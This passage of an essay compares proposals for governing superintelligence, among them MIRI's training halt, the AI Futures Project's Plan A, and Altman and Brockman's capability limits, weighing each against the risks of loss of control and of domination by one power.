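The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it safe. Its researchers have drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a thousandth of the level at which MacAskill's project would start to require permission. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments should be prepared to bomb a data centre that breaks such a ban.

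People who expect extinction have a strong reason to accept a dominant power only if it would greatly reduce the risk. If it cut the risk from 90 percent in a multipolar world to 12 percent, the break-even rule would allow domination to destroy up to 89 percent of a free future's value. MIRI does not expect such a reduction. It thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, so a dominant power that built one would die along with its subjects. On that view, the risk under domination (*u*) is as high as the risk in a multipolar world (*m*), so accepting domination would not make anyone safer.

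MIRI's researchers admit that enforcing a halt would open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the world faces now. America would also lose its technological lead under the agreement. The agreement has one clear advantage over plans that give superintelligence to a trusted group, because nobody would have a superintelligence to dominate others with. But the enforcing powers could still dominate smaller countries, and the halt might last for decades.

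Plan A would slow AI development rather than stop it. The AI Futures Project explains that, in the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the plan treats two outcomes as unacceptable, loss of control and a monopoly on superintelligence, even a temporary one, by a few executives, officials or states. Plan A is the clearest case of a strategy that refuses to accept domination in exchange for safety. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the delay is also meant to spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible.

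Under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the US and Chinese governments would first take control of the chip supply. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments could order them to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Most existing chips would be easy to find because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would help trace the rest. The article calls this control "easy" because the companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". If that is why it is easy, the plan depends on existing domination. The plan would prevent a new monopoly on superintelligence, but it would give Washington and Beijing joint control over the chips that every other country needs.

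Some critics doubt that controlling chips would be enough, because a researcher might publish an algorithm so efficient that a small data centre could run a superintelligence. The plan also tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, and its proponents seriously consider a longer halt as an alternative. Secret projects are another danger. If research is open, both governments will learn of any breakthrough, and either might secretly run the new system first. The agreement would then hold only if both feared losing control more than they feared each other.

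The case for Plan A can hold even if the agreement is temporary. If it collapsed after five years, the race would resume with five more years of safety research completed and more people aware of the danger. But a collapse could be worse than no agreement if it left both sides with far more computing power and much less trust. Larsen, one of the plan's proponents, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

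Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of slowdown on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limit could rise over time, but companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

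Altman and Brockman's limit protects people from domination by machines, but it does not settle which people would be in control. A government could use AI that stayed within the limit to dominate everyone without AI. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* addresses that danger by calling for a balance in which no actor or small group "can dominate the rest". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that Altman warned in August that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI. But OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company may sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment" for resilience, so OpenAI does not rule out every loss of people's power.

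A common limit could reduce domination by one power, an effect that Altman and Brockman do not emphasise. If the leader had to wait at the limit for seven months, a rival seven months behind could catch up. But this works only if the limit covers everyone, and a limit on American companies alone could hand the lead to China. Altman and Brockman know that enforcement would be hard. In 2023 they and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also want an international body that could slow development if necessary.

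The companies would also need a way to measure how capable an AI system is. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If the companies choose the measure and judge one another's safeguards, everyone else will have to rely on their judgement.

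### The strategies compared

None of these strategies gives a number for how bad domination would be, so anyone applying the break-even rule to them has to supply one.

| Strategy | Catastrophe feared most | Who could hold unchecked power | Cost assigned to domination | How dominance ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Chinese dominance | United States | None if American, enormous if Chinese | A deal on American terms | US government, with allies |
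| Amodei | Autocratic takeover, and increasingly loss of control | Coalition of democracies | High for citizens, lower for outsiders | No date; adversaries accept the coalition's terms | Democratic governments and AI companies |
| US policy | Losing the race | United States, if its lead became decisive | None | No end planned | US government and companies |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | War, terrorism and loss of control | A few great powers, over weaker states | Denies the trade; no price for weaker states | Deterrence stops it from starting | States able to sabotage |
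| Chinese proposals | Technological monopoly by other states | Each government, over its own people | Near-constraint between states, none within them | Equal rights for states | Governments, through the UN |
| MacAskill's project | Loss of control and world dictatorship | Founding members, above all the United States | Substantial, but below feasibility and a monopoly | New treaty within five years of AGI | Nine founders, with an American majority |
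| Bostrom's open investment | Conflict over AGI and its unsafe development | Leading companies or their home government | Compensates outsiders with shares | No fixed end | Shareholders and regulators |
| MIRI's halt | Extinction through loss of control | Enforcing powers, over AI development | Some, but less than the present course | When superintelligence can be made safe | Coalition led by the United States and China |
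| Plan A | Loss of control and monopoly | United States and China, over chips | Denies the trade; rejects even a temporary monopoly | Power spreads before superintelligence in 2040 | United States and China, with other countries |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Loss of human control | Whoever commands AI within the limit | Constraint against rule by AI; none set for rule by people | Limits rise as safeguards improve | AI companies, perhaps with an international body |
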